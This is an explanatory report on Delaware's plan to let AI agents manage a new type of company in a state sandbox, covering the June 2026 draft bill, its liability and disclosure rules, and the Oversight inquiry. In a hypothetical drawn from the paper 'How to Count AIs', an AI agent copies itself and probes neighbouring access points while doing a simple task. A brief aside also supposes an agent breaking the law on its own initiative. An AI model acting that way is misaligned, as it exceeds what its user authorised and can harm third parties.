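# Delaware officials' response to the October 2026 House Oversight inquiry on AI-run companies

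## How Delaware came to plan companies run by AI agents, 2024 to spring 2026

Delaware is drafting a law that would let an AI agent manage a new kind of business, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), in a trial under state supervision. On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, sent Governor Matt Meyer a letter requesting documents about the plan (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). There is little public record of the state's response. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter, and the plan was still only a proposed law on 19 November, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026).

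Here, an AI agent is an AI system that makes decisions and takes actions, such as signing contracts or paying suppliers, to pursue a goal without a person directing each step. The term covers a system that negotiates a contract, accepts it and pays the first invoice, but not a chatbot that drafts the contract for someone to read.

### Why company law matters to Delaware

An American business can form under the law of any state, even one where it has no offices, and Delaware has long been the favourite choice. Spotlight Delaware's *Civics 101 Special Series* (2026) traces this to 1899, when the state wrote a general set of company laws and founders no longer had to go through a legislature to incorporate. Businesses also come for the Court of Chancery, a specialist business court with a century of past decisions that lawyers can consult. Another attraction is the company statute, which a committee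 of the state bar association reviews every year and lawmakers routinely change to suit business.

The Delaware Division of Corporations, in its *2025 Annual Report*, counted 2,287,728 registered businesses at the end of 2025, more than two for every resident of the state. They brought in $2,050.4 million in the 2025 fiscal year, about $1.85 billion of it from annual taxes and most of the rest from fees. That is about a third of all state revenue, as Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported in May, and it is the usual explanation for how Delaware manages without a sales tax. The one-third figure is approximate, since the $2.1 billion that officials now expect from companies is a little under 30 per cent of the $7.3 billion spending limit for the budget year that began in July 2026.

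Officials have had reason to worry about this income. Elon Musk moved Tesla and SpaceX out of Delaware after losing a case in its courts, and Dell, Coinbase and Dropbox are among the companies that followed. The number of registered businesses still grew by about 10 per cent between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, but the Division of Corporations took in slightly less in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2023. Rick Geisenberger, a former state finance secretary, told a budget panel in May 2026 that two years of nearly flat revenue during a strong stock market were "totally unprecedented".

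The state caps the annual payment at $250,000 even for the largest corporations, so it cannot make up the difference from a few very large companies. A new type of company that people register in large numbers would help. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, said at a public meeting in June 2026 that a new entity form would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", Spotlight Delaware reported. Neither she nor the governor has presented the AIC as a remedy for flat revenue, and the link is an inference.

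### Members, managers and limited liability

More than 70% of Delaware's registered businesses are limited liability companies (LLCs). The AIC would be a separate kind of entity, but people debating it use LLC terms.

An LLC has one or more owners, called members, each of which may be a human being or another company. By default the members also run the business, and those who hold more than half of the rights to its profits make the decisions. The members can instead sign an agreement that appoints a manager to run the company. The manager need not own any part of the company and can make contracts that bind it.

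The Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* makes an LLC alone responsible for its debts, including unpaid bills and damages for injuries. If a bakery owned through an LLC owes its flour supplier $50,000 and has $10,000 in the bank, the supplier can take the $10,000 but not the baker's house. The statute shields members and managers only from liability that arises "solely by reason of" holding those positions, so a baker who personally defrauds the supplier is still liable for the fraud. Members can also give up the protection by agreement, as small-business owners often do when a bank insists on a personal guarantee.

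Under existing law, a manager can delegate any or all of the work of running the company, and nothing prevents a manager from using software to do it. But the manager must be a "person", which the Delaware Code defines with a long list: human beings, partnerships, corporations, trusts, estates, governments and "any other individual or entity". AI systems are not on the list. A lawyer might argue that an AI agent is an "entity", but that would be an odd reading of a list of people and organisations. On the ordinary reading, the manager must be a human being or a legal body even if software does all the work, a requirement that the AIC would remove.

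The state proposes to test AI-run companies first in a regulatory sandbox, a time-limited trial in which selected firms operate under relaxed rules and state supervision. Regulators can see what goes wrong on a small scale before lawmakers decide on permanent rules.

### From a commission on government AI to HJR 7

In 2024 both chambers of Delaware's legislature, the General Assembly, voted unanimously to create the AI Commission that later took up the idea of companies run by AI agents. Governor John Carney, Meyer's predecessor, signed the law on 17 July, and at the first meeting a week later the members elected Krista Griffith, a Democratic state representative, as chair. Spotlight Delaware (2024) described the Commission's initial task as advising on state agencies' use of AI and identifying where generative AI, which produces text and images, carried high risks. By the autumn the Commission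 had set up two subcommittees, one to train state employees and the public and one to study whether Delaware could build its own AI model. Griffith's account of that first year, in the Commission's *Annual Report on the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission* (2024), mentions neither AI agents nor company law.

Under its governing statute, the Delaware Code's *Delaware Artificial Intelligence (AI) Commission*, which expires in 2034, the Commission can study, recommend and report, but it cannot make rules or license anyone. The governor and the General Assembly can refer new duties to it. It has 23 voting members. Twelve serve by virtue of their office, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, and they can send others in their place. Legislative leaders and the governor appoint the rest.

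In June 2025 the legislature passed House Joint Resolution 7 (HJR 7), which directed the Commission to work with the Secretary of State on a sandbox for AI agents. According to the legislative log in Open States' *HJR 7* (2025), the resolution was introduced on 25 June, passed the House by 40 votes to none the next day, and passed the Senate by 21 to none on 30 June. Meyer signed it on 23 July. Griffith was the main sponsor. Two of the other four sponsors were Republicans, Senator Brian Pettyjohn and Representative Jeff Spiegelman, who were their party's whips in the two chambers and also sat on the Commission. The later inquiry came from a Republican in Washington, but at this stage no Delaware legislator from either party voted against the idea.

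HJR 7 did not change company law. The governor's press release, Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025), acknowledged that a sandbox "requires actual legislation to become reality" but was otherwise promotional. It listed corporate governance, biotechnology, healthcare, chemicals and financial services as possible fields for testing, and said that unnamed West Coast technology firms were already eager to take part.

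Sources differ on what the Commission had to produce. According to the press release, it would draft "comprehensive legislation" for the General Assembly by January 2026. BillTrack50's *DE HJR7* (2025), a machine-written summary on a bill-tracking site, says it had to submit a written report of findings and recommendations to the governor, legislative leaders and other offices by 2 January 2026. A report is much less work than a finished bill, and whether the Commission was late depends partly on which description is right.

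### More questions than answers

The Commission took up its new task on 25 July 2025, two days after the signing. It approved work on a sandbox and chose corporate governance as the first field to explore, as Government Technology reported in *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*. Griffith said the framework could later serve other sectors.

Patibanda-Sanchez told the members that an AI agent might raise money or buy companies but probably could not start an LLC, because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. She asked whether Delaware should allow it to, and what businesses would gain. "We've realized that we have way more questions than any kind of answer," she said. She still favoured going ahead with the project, which she called "a little scary sometimes", and argued that Delaware was the right place for it. Another member, the lawyer Molly DiBianca, described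 it as a way for a small state to compete.

At the same meeting, Patrick Callahan, a former technology entrepreneur whom Carney had appointed to the Commission the previous autumn, said that a sandbox would have regulators "and the public, involved from the start". Callahan, who holds no elected office, became chair of the new Sandbox Subcommittee, which was to turn the idea into a framework. The Delaware AI Commission's *Subcommittees*, an undated membership list, lists fifteen members for the subcommittee, including Griffith, Pettyjohn and Representative Cyndie Romer, another sponsor of HJR 7, as well as Travis Laster, a judge of the Court of Chancery, and Owen Lefkon of the Attorney General's office. The subcommittee could thus get expert advice on company law and enforcement from people who might one day have to deal with an AIC in court.

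Patibanda-Sanchez is not on that list. She formed a separate group to look into how a sandbox might be structured, and she reported on its work to the subcommittee late in 2025. Much of the early design seems to have come from her group, since the subcommittee planned to "refine those ideas into potential draft legislation", according to the Delaware AI Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). The report does not name the members of the Secretary's group.

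### What the Commission had delivered by January 2026

Griffith sent the annual report to the governor and the General Assembly on 22 December 2025, eleven days before the deadline. By then the Commission had a subcommittee, a chosen field and ideas from the Secretary of State's group, but no bill. The subcommittee was still "actively working towards a draft regulatory framework" and expected to start on legislation "in coming weeks".

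The Commission missed its deadline for the task as the governor described it. Whether it met the lighter duty in the BillTrack50 summary is less clear. The annual report went to the right people in time, and the Commission may have considered that enough. But the report has only one paragraph on the sandbox, which describes work in progress and contains no findings about AI agents and no recommendations. No separate report under HJR 7 has surfaced.

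The draft bill, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026, five months after the deadline, and leaves the sponsor's name blank. Romer told Spotlight Delaware that month that the General Assembly would not consider the proposal until 2027. The plan was therefore already late and awaiting the 2027 session well before Comer wrote to the governor.

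### The officials and their powers

Matt Meyer, a Democrat, became governor in January 2025. He can sign or veto legislation, appoints three members of the AI Commission, and chooses the Secretary of State. He has also been the plan's most visible promoter. In April 2026 the investor Mark Cuban posted on X that some US state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to hold a steady value. Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to Delaware's sandbox initiative.

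Patibanda-Sanchez has the most practical influence over the plan. Her department includes the Division of Corporations, which registers every Delaware company and collects its taxes and fees. Her office gives her a seat on the AI Commission, HJR 7 made her its partner in the work, and her own group supplied ideas for the design. Under the June draft, she would also sit on the committee that decides which firms enter the sandbox. She would then help supervise a trial she had helped design, and its success would bring the state money through her department.

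Griffith is influential because she holds several posts. She chairs the Commission, where she sets its meetings and oversees its agendas and minutes, and the June draft would also give the Commission's chair a seat on the sandbox committee. She also chairs the House Judiciary Committee, sits on Callahan's subcommittee and was the prime sponsor of HJR 7.

Senator Stephanie Hansen, also a Democrat, has been on the Commission since its first meeting and co-sponsored HJR 7. When Meyer signed it, she said that testing AI agents in corporate governance would put Delaware "ahead of other states". She does not appear on the list of Sandbox Subcommittee members, so her formal power over the plan comes from her votes on the Commission and in the Senate. Her Senate vote could matter more than usual because the June draft needs the votes of three-fifths of all members elected to each chamber, which is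 25 of the 41 representatives and 13 of the 21 senators.

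## What the June 2026 draft bill would allow

The Delaware House of Representatives' June draft would add two chapters to Title 6 of the Delaware Code. Chapter 80 (§ 8001 to § 8013) would set up the regulatory sandbox. Chapter 81 (starting at § 81-101) would create the AIC and determine who pays when one causes harm. Chapter 81 is subject to Chapter 80 (§ 81-101(b)), so the sandbox rules take precedence.

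### Who could apply and who would decide

Only an entity organised under Delaware law could apply to the sandbox (§ 8005(b)), and the draft's definition of "entity" excludes individuals (§ 8001(8)). The applicant has to become the AIC's single member during the trial, so every member would be a corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. An individual who wanted to take part could set up an LLC and have it apply. Chapter 81 is wider and would let a human being own an AIC (§ 81-102(16)), so TechSpot's description of the single member as either a person or an entity is right for that chapter but not for the trial.

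Under § 8005(c), an applicant would have to describe in its application form the business it wants an AI agent to run, the risks to customers and the public, and its plan for ending the test early. It would also have to disclose convictions, civil judgments and regulatory action against itself and its key staff, swear that it can terminate the AI agent, and prove that it and the future AIC have enough capital.

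Applicants could also use the form to list every state law, regulation or licensing rule from which they want an exemption. The agency that enforces a rule could refuse to waive it, and the refusal would be binding (§ 8006(d)(4)). Criminal law, consumer protection law and liability for civil damages would stay in force for everyone (§ 8003(d)). The draft does not otherwise limit which exemptions an applicant can request. Callahan, the subcommittee's chair, told Spotlight Delaware in June that officials would "find out when people apply".

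A new Sandbox Committee with ten voting members would decide on applications (§ 8002). The Secretary of State would chair it. The other voting members would be the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, the chair of the AI Commission, four people appointed by the governor and two appointed by the Secretary. Since the governor also chooses the Secretary, his administration would fill seven of the ten voting seats, and six votes would be enough to approve an application. Four legislators, one from each party in each chamber, would sit on the committee without a vote.

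The Secretary of State, or someone she picks, would also serve as Sandbox Administrator and handle the daily work. The Administrator would have ten business days to review an application, consult other agencies and make a recommendation. The committee would normally decide within 30 days of the filing, though some extensions would be allowed. It would have to consider whether the applicant understands what it is testing and can protect customers if the test fails (§ 8006(e)). Nobody could appeal the committee's decision to admit or reject an applicant (§ 8006(h)).

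### Forming the company and dealing with customers

An approved applicant would create the AIC by filing a certificate of formation with the Secretary of State (§ 81-201). The certificate would name the AIC, its member and its registered agent (the local representative who accepts legal papers), state that an AI agent manages the company, and describe the company's purpose. No other information would be allowed, so the certificate would not identify the AI system in charge. The operating agreement between the member and the AIC would summarize the system's structure, abilities and training (§ 81-205(c)), but the draft does not require anyone to file that agreement.

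As TechSpot reported, an AIC could have any lawful purpose except banking (§ 81-203(a)). Each AIC would still have to stay within its statement of purpose (§ 81-204) and the application the committee approved. For example, an AIC admitted to buy office supplies could not start trading shares.

The draft excludes no other dangerous business by name. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC could do "anything that a company can do". Asked whether that included running a small nuclear power plant, he laughed and said "fair enough", but added that he did not think a company would try it. In practice, either the committee would have to reject such an applicant or another law would have to stop it.

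The member would have to put in cash, or securities that it can quickly sell for cash, before the AIC starts work (§ 81-402(a)). The AIC would also pay an annual tax of $1,000 (§ 81-802).

Before dealing with a customer or supplier, the AIC would have to disclose information including the member's name and contact details, the test's temporary nature and expected end date, and the member's liability protection (§ 8008(a)). It would also have to state that Delaware does not endorse the product and give contact details for complaints. A customer or supplier that goes ahead after receiving these disclosures would accept that only the Delaware Court of Chancery can hear a dispute about the transaction.

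An AIC may test its product only with counterparties (§ 8007(b)), which must be entities (§ 8001(6)), a term that excludes individuals. Read literally, the bill would let an AIC sell to a restaurant but not to a person eating there. The drafters may not have intended this, since the required disclosures include where to send consumer protection complaints. If the text doesn't change, the trial would mainly involve dealings between businesses.

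### What the AI agent could decide alone

The AI agent would manage the AIC's "business and affairs" and act as the company's legal agent (§ 81-301(a)), so its contracts would bind the company. It could choose suppliers, set prices and take on debt without anyone's approval, as long as it kept to the statement of purpose and the operating agreement. No section requires a person to approve transactions above a certain size. The AI agent could also decide to pay profits to the member, provided the AIC kept enough capital afterwards (§§ 81-406 and 81-407). It would have to document every action in a record, which could be signed electronically (§ 81-301(c)).

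An AIC could sue in its own name (§ 81-204), but only the member could start and pursue a case to enforce the company's rights (§ 81-702). If a customer refused to pay, the AI agent could send reminders, but the member would have to go to court. The restriction does not mention defending a case, so the AI agent could perhaps direct the company's defence. Early accounts of the plan left out this exception to the agent's powers. Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, chief executive of the AI company Norm Ai, wrote in Fortune (2026) that an AIC could sue and be sued "at the agent's direction", and Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents might file lawsuits.

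Many legal claims depend on what someone knew or intended, which is hard to establish for software, so the draft uses presumptions (§ 81-103). A court would presume that the AI agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. If an AI agent told a customer that a warehouse had working sprinklers while an inspection report in its files showed they were broken, the AIC could not easily escape a fraud claim by arguing that software has no knowledge. These presumptions do not extend to the member, which makes it easier to sue the company than its owner.

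### What people would still have to do

The member would choose the AI agent, sign official filings under penalty of perjury (§ 81-111) and keep the AIC funded. If the AIC lost its AI agent, the member would have to appoint another within 30 days and run the business itself in the meantime (§ 81-301(d)). The member would also owe the AIC duties of loyalty and care (§ 81-405). The draft places no such duties on the AI agent, which would only have to follow the operating agreement and the statute.

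Because the member would be a legal entity during the trial, the draft also requires people in certain roles. The applicant must name an individual as its contact with the state, and the member has an individual representative whose details go to the registered agent. The registered agent must have a Delaware office where someone is generally present during business hours, and must already serve more than 50 companies that are not AICs (§ 81-109). Someone suing an AIC could therefore deliver the papers to that office.

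The draft bill does not require a person to check the AI agent's decisions before they take effect. Its closest requirement is that the committee consider, when reviewing an application, whether the applicant has a sufficient plan to monitor the test. How closely anyone watched an AIC would depend on that plan and on any conditions the committee attached.

### Supervision, shutdown and the end of the trial

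The Administrator could demand records from a participant at any time (§ 8012(b)), and the committee could make rules requiring regular reports. Participants would have to report adverse events, data breaches and early failures, and keep their records for at least two years after leaving the sandbox (§ 8010).

The Administrator could also suspend a participant at once and order its AIC dissolved (§ 8009(e)). The Administrator could do this for activity outside the AIC's purpose, for conduct "contrary to public policy or harmful to the interests of this State", or on reasonable grounds to believe that the participant was breaking the law or was about to. The participant could appeal to the Sandbox Committee, which the Secretary of State chairs, so she could hear an appeal against her own decision. If the committee itself suspended a participant, there would be no appeal.

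A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General could also take the slower route of asking the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that had too little capital, acted unlawfully, strayed from its purpose or went 30 days without an AI agent (§ 81-601). None of these powers would let officials switch off the software themselves. The state would rely on the participant to do that, which has sworn that it can.

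The whole sandbox would last 30 months, the figure TechSpot reported (§ 8003(b)). Each participant would have at most 24 months to finish its test, starting the day it received a registration number (§ 8007(a)(2)). It would have to give notice at least 30 days before its period ended and wind down the test within 60 days of the end, or stop immediately if it gave no notice (§ 8009). It would also have to perform any continuing duties from its sales, such as those under a maintenance contract, or find someone else to do so.

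Patibanda-Sanchez told the June meeting that she wanted to move the AIC rules out of the sandbox and into permanent law if the test went well, Spotlight Delaware reported. Under the draft, however, the law would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it (Section 5 of the bill). The state could take up to six months to start the programme, and the sandbox would then run for 30 months, so the sandbox and the law could end on the same day. The committee's final report would be due up to six months after the last test finished (§ 8013(b)). Legislators might therefore have to choose between an extension and a permanent law before they had the report, and the duty to publish it might lapse before it was due.

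The end of a test would not by itself dissolve the AIC, and the draft has no rule for an AIC that still exists when the law expires. The same problem applies to claims, because some people with claims against an AIC would have three years to sue after it closes and publishes a notice (§ 81-604), and that period could easily outlast the law.

### When the member would have to pay

As in an LLC, the member would not owe the company's debts "solely by reason of being or acting as a member" (§ 81-303(a)). The draft also adds a protection suited to a company run by software. Under general legal principles, someone who acts through an agent often has to pay for harm the agent causes, and a court can hold an owner liable for a company that was merely the owner's tool, or "instrumentality". The draft would block both arguments against the member, but only if the AIC was "adequately capitalized" at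 the time of the harmful act (§ 81-303(c)).

To count as adequately capitalised, an AIC must meet all of these conditions (§ 81-102(1)):

- It can continue as a going concern.
- It has sufficient capital for the businesses in which it engages.
- It can pay its debts as they fall due.
- Its total assets are greater than its liabilities, including possible future ones, plus a minimum capital amount.
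- Its cash and near-cash holdings at least equal that minimum amount.

The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure or formula. The meaning of "sufficient capital" is also open to argument, because a business with modest daily expenses can cause a very large loss.

Even when an AIC has adequate capital, the member is liable in the following cases (§ 81-303(d)):

- The member used the AIC to engage in fraud.
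- The member used the AIC to engage in a wilful violation of law.
- The member caused or allowed the AIC to conduct business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the statement of purpose.

The bill's definition of "wilful" includes a person who "should have known" that the law prohibited that kind of conduct (§ 81-102(29)), so carelessness about the law could be enough. But the member must also have used the AIC for the violation, which a victim might struggle to prove if an AI agent broke the law on its own initiative. The exception for business outside the stated purpose is easier to meet in one respect, because it also applies to a member that merely allowed the conduct.

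The member would also remain liable for its own conduct under other law (§ 81-302(c)). A victim might argue, for example, that the member negligently chose an AI agent plainly unfit for the job.

Press accounts of the shield each left something out. TechSpot listed the exceptions for fraud, wilful lawbreaking and activities outside the stated purpose, but did not mention that the protection also depends on funding the company. Patibanda-Sanchez and Nay, in Fortune, included the funding condition but omitted the exception for activities outside the company's purpose. They also made the funding rule sound more automatic than it is. A member with an underfunded AIC loses the protection against agency and instrumentality claims, but the victim must still win one of those claims.

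### A worked example

The following case is invented. Coldline AIC controls refrigeration for food wholesalers, and its member is an LLC. Coldline has $50,000 in cash and no debts, and the Secretary of State has set the minimum capital amount at $25,000. Its AI agent shuts down the wrong cooling unit, and a wholesaler loses $400,000 of stock. A court finds Coldline liable for the full loss.

If Coldline was adequately capitalised before the accident, none of the exceptions applies, and the liability shield works as its drafters intended, the wholesaler collects Coldline's $50,000 and bears the other $350,000 itself. The wholesaler might collect slightly less, because any unpaid annual tax comes first in an insolvency (§ 81-802(f)) and Coldline would usually have to reimburse the LLC's costs in related lawsuits (§ 81-704(a)) from the same $50,000.

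The LLC would owe the remaining $350,000 if one of the exceptions applied. One could apply if Coldline's stated purpose covered only office air conditioning and the LLC knew that Coldline had taken on food warehouses.

A separate funding rule might produce the same result without any wrongdoing. A member must add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized" (§ 81-402(b)), and a creditor can enforce that duty on the AIC's behalf (§ 81-403(c)). After the judgment, Coldline owes $400,000 and has $50,000. To be adequately capitalized again, it needs more than $425,000 in assets (the debt plus the $25,000 minimum), so the LLC would have to pay in more than $375,000. The wholesaler could then collect everything it was owed.

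Read this way, the duty to add capital would cancel much of the liability shield. The LLC would reply that § 81-303(a) protects it from liability "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". It might also dissolve Coldline, because the draft caps a member's liability for claims against a dissolved AIC at the value of the assets the member received after dissolution (§ 81-604(d)). The draft does not settle which provision prevails, and the wholesaler stands to gain or lose $350,000 depending on the answer. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, noted that law professor Ann Lipton has questioned whether an AIC would give owners the intended protection at all.

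If the Secretary had set the minimum capital at $100,000, Coldline would have been underfunded from the start. The wholesaler could then argue that the LLC was responsible for Coldline because Coldline was its agent or instrumentality, and recover the full $400,000 if it won. If that argument failed, the wholesaler could still try to make the LLC pay in the missing $50,000 or so, which would bring its total recovery to about $100,000.

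Insurance could also reduce the loss, but the draft does not require it. An AIC "may" buy insurance for liability connected with the member's role (§ 81-704(c)), and its general powers seem broad enough to let it buy ordinary business insurance too. The committee could perhaps require a policy as a condition of entry, since it can attach conditions to an approval (§ 8006(d)(5)). If the AIC had a $300,000 policy that covered the accident, the wholesaler would recover $350,000.

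| Invented case: $400,000 loss, $50,000 in the AIC | From the AIC | From the member or insurer | Victim's total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adequate capital, no exception, no duty to top up for the loss | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Adequate capital, but the court enforces the duty to top up | $50,000 | $350,000 | $400,000 |
| Fraud, wilful violation or business outside the purpose | $50,000 | $350,000 | $400,000 |
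| $100,000 minimum, agency or instrumentality claim succeeds | $50,000 | $350,000 | $400,000 |
| $100,000 minimum, member pays only the missing capital | $50,000 | about $50,000 | about $100,000 |
| Adequate capital, no top-up, $300,000 insurance policy | $50,000 | $300,000 | $350,000 |

A creditor can collect only as much of the member's share as the member can pay. If the LLC behind Coldline had $20,000, the wholesaler could win its case and still lose most of its money, because the LLC's owners also have limited liability. The application process is meant to guard against this by requiring proof that the applicant is adequately capitalised, but the draft defines that term only for an AIC, so it is unclear how much money the applicant would need.

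### Which records the public could see

Delaware's Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives the public access to state records unless an exemption applies. The draft would exempt any record of an applicant or participant that the Administrator or the committee receives or obtains while running the sandbox (§ 8011(a)). The exemption would cover applications, test plans, financial information, regular reports and accounts of accidents. Committee members, including the four legislators, would have to keep the records confidential (§ 8002(h)).

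The Delaware Code's *Freedom of Information Act* (§ 10002(o)) already protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. The draft goes further by exempting a record regardless of its content. An agency that refused to release a report of an AI agent's mistake would have to justify the refusal under existing law, but under the draft it could simply cite the new exemption.

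Officials could still share the records with other state agencies, federal agencies, foreign regulators, grand juries and state auditors (§ 8011(b)). The list does not name the General Assembly or Congress. Law enforcement agencies could use the records in court proceedings.

Certificates of formation and other company filings would be public records (§ 81-117), so anyone could find out an AIC's name, member and stated purpose. The committee would have to publish a final report, and it could publish interim reports with the number of applicants and test results (§ 8013). Counterparties would receive the required disclosures, and the draft does not prohibit them from sharing these.

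The committee's meetings would probably also be open. The committee appears to fit the Delaware Code's definition of a public body, and the draft does not exempt it from the rules on meetings. It could close a meeting to discuss confidential records, but it would have to vote in public and keep minutes showing how each member voted. Its approval orders, which must list the laws a participant may ignore (§ 8006(g)), seem to fall outside the new exemption because the committee writes them itself. Officials might still remove details taken from an application.

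The exemption would cover only records from the sandbox. Papers about how officials and outside companies developed the plan would remain subject to the ordinary FOIA rules.

### Why the bill needs three-fifths of each chamber

The higher voting threshold comes from the bill's tax provisions, not from its subject, AI. Article VIII, § 11 of the Delaware Constitution requires three-fifths of all members of each chamber to approve any new tax or licence fee. The bill's synopsis cites that section and gives no other reason for the threshold. The constitution makes no exception for small taxes such as the $1,000 annual tax on AICs. Because the threshold counts all members, an absence would have the same effect as a no vote.

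## The case for the plan and the legal objections, June to October 2026

Delaware officials made most of their public case for the AIC in June and July 2026, at open meetings and in a short article in *Fortune*. By the end of September, the Department of State was declining to answer questions about the plan. When Comer's letter arrived in October, the state's published position consisted of that article and some remarks at meetings and to reporters.

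### The argument for giving AI agents a legal identity

Supporters argued that AI agents already do business. At a June meeting, Callahan said the investment bank Morgan Stanley was giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms, Spotlight Delaware reported. He said nobody was clearly accountable when such dealings went wrong, and called this "a problem for the ordinary Delawareans and counterparties on the other side".

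Morgan Stanley is an odd example of that problem. A bank is easy to find and sue, and it presumably knows which client is using an AI agent on its platform. The gap is wider when software acts for someone whom nobody can identify, and the Fortune article put more weight on that case. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, argued roughly as follows:

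1. Software can now make contracts and pay suppliers on its own. Nothing in the law of several states clearly prevents an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge, a point Nay had made in a 2023 essay in the journal Science.
2. A ban would not work, because the technology and the people behind it would push past the law's limits.
3. If the law gives the AI system a legal identity instead, victims get a "defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach", and others can trace what the system did.
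4. If the United States offers no such arrangement, the business will move offshore and onto anonymous networks that no court can reach.
5. Delaware should therefore test AI-run companies under supervision, with money set aside for claims and a way to shut a system down, and let legislators judge the results.

The third step is the most persuasive. *How to Count AIs*, a legal paper from March 2026, opens with an imagined example of why tracing is hard. A phone user agrees to let an AI agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult another company's model, while a group of cheap open-source agents probes nearby access points. If one of these agents broke a neighbour's equipment, the neighbour might never learn which program was responsible or who ran it. If an AIC had done the work, the neighbour could sue it, whichever copy caused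 the damage.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez gave no evidence for the second and fourth steps. People who want to stay anonymous are unlikely to volunteer for a programme that asks about their convictions and lets the state inspect their records, so the trial would mostly attract firms already willing to identify themselves. Officials could learn from those firms, but the anonymous operators would carry on as before. A ban is also not the only alternative, since Delaware could keep its present rule that a person or legal body must be the manager and answer for the software.

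The article also pointed out that the modern corporation, the series LLC (an LLC divided into compartments with separate assets and debts) and the public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) all met resistance before businesses adopted them widely. This is weak support because the list leaves out company types that failed.

### Norm Ai's part in the plan

Norm Ai builds legal and regulatory rules into AI systems. Its part in the plan is publicly known mainly from the Fortune article (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), which described "a public-private partnership led by Norm Ai" that was developing a "framework for industry engagement with AICs". The article's first headline, on 13 July, announced that the Secretary of State was partnering with the company. A day later, the headline was *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, which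 left out Norm Ai, although the sentence about the partnership remained in the text. Norm Ai reprinted the article on its website with a note calling it an announcement of its "partnership with the state of Delaware".

The terms of that partnership are not public. The Philadelphia public broadcaster WHYY asked the Department of State whether Delaware was paying Norm Ai and what written agreements the two had. The department declined to answer, according to WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*, published on 30 September. Norm Ai's note doesn't include the terms either.

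It is also unclear whether Norm Ai helped write the bill. *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, published in a practising lawyer's newsletter, The Innovation Attorney, describes the statute as "drafted alongside Norm Ai". But Spotlight Delaware named Zeberkiewicz, of the Wilmington law firm Richards Layton & Finger, as the principal drafter and did not mention Norm Ai. "Industry engagement" could mean recruiting firms for the trial rather than helping to write the law.

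Norm Ai could gain from the plan in any case. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, called it "the catch" that the official who would run the scheme and the founder of the firm building it had written the article together. The Innovation Attorney put Norm Ai's value at $1.2 billion in June 2026. It reported that the company's legally trained staff encode the limits of an AI agent's authority, and that a second AI system checks each action against those limits and keeps a record. Every AIC would need a way to document its agent's actions, so each would be a possible customer.

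The newsletter went further, claiming that an AI agent's contract would bind an AIC only if a compliance system could prove that the agent had authority. Such a condition would make a product like Norm Ai's nearly compulsory, but the June draft doesn't contain it. The draft makes the AI agent the company's legal agent (§ 81-301(a)). Comer later raised the question of industry influence. Public information before his letter showed that Norm Ai had a commercial interest and worked closely with the Secretary of State, but not that it had obtained any particular clause.

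### The money from formation fees

At the AI Commission's June meeting, Patibanda-Sanchez said Delaware would benefit from fees for forming AICs, as it does from fees for forming LLCs, Spotlight Delaware reported. The "huge benefit" she predicted depended on the trial producing a new entity form.

The trial itself would bring in little revenue. Under the Delaware House of Representatives draft, the application fee could cover only the cost of running the programme (§ 8005(d)). The Secretary could also charge for processing company filings (§ 81-110(a)(4)), and each AIC would owe the $1,000 annual tax. At that rate, Delaware would need about 20,500 AICs to add 1 per cent to the $2,050.4 million that the Division of Corporations collected in fiscal 2025. A committee would have to review every application, so it is unlikely to admit anywhere near that many.

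The state would therefore earn significant revenue only if the AIC became permanent and popular, which gives it a reason to judge the trial favorably. The Innovation Attorney asked whether Delaware's financial stake would lead the General Assembly to make the AIC permanent before courts had tested it. The Fortune article did not mention revenue.

### What legislators had said

Most of the legislators' recorded support predates the draft. Delaware News reported that when Meyer signed HJR 7 in July 2025, Griffith said the state had to ensure that AI developed in ways that were "ethical, transparent, and beneficial to all communities", and described the sandbox as an investment in the economy, the workforce and "the public trust". It also quoted Hansen as saying at the signing that "it's our job to ensure that it's being utilized responsibly". Two days later, Griffith told the Commission that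 corporate governance was a natural place to start because so many companies are incorporated in Delaware, according to Government Technology.

None of this was approval of the June draft, which did not yet exist. Griffith is not known to have commented publicly on the draft in the months before Comer's letter, and Romer's reported comment in June 2026 concerned only the timetable. The defence of the liability rule came from Patibanda-Sanchez and Zeberkiewicz, neither of whom sits in the legislature that would have to pass it.

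### Whether existing law already allows it

In July, David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Bloomberg Law that the plan looked like "a solution in search of a problem", WHYY later reported. The Fortune article supports his view, because if several states already allow an AI agent to run a company, or at least do not clearly forbid it, businesses there may not need a new type of company.

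In San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna already chooses stock, sets prices and hires staff for a small shop, Andon Market. The shop opened in April 2026 as an experiment, Quinn reported. Several states have passed laws recognising businesses governed through blockchain software, which runs on a ledger shared among many computers. Delaware's plan differs from these because it would name an AI agent as the legal manager.

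Delaware may not be among the "several states" Nay mentioned. Patibanda-Sanchez had doubted that an AI agent could start an LLC there. Even in Delaware, software could probably do nearly everything for an LLC today, as long as a person or legal entity remained the manager.

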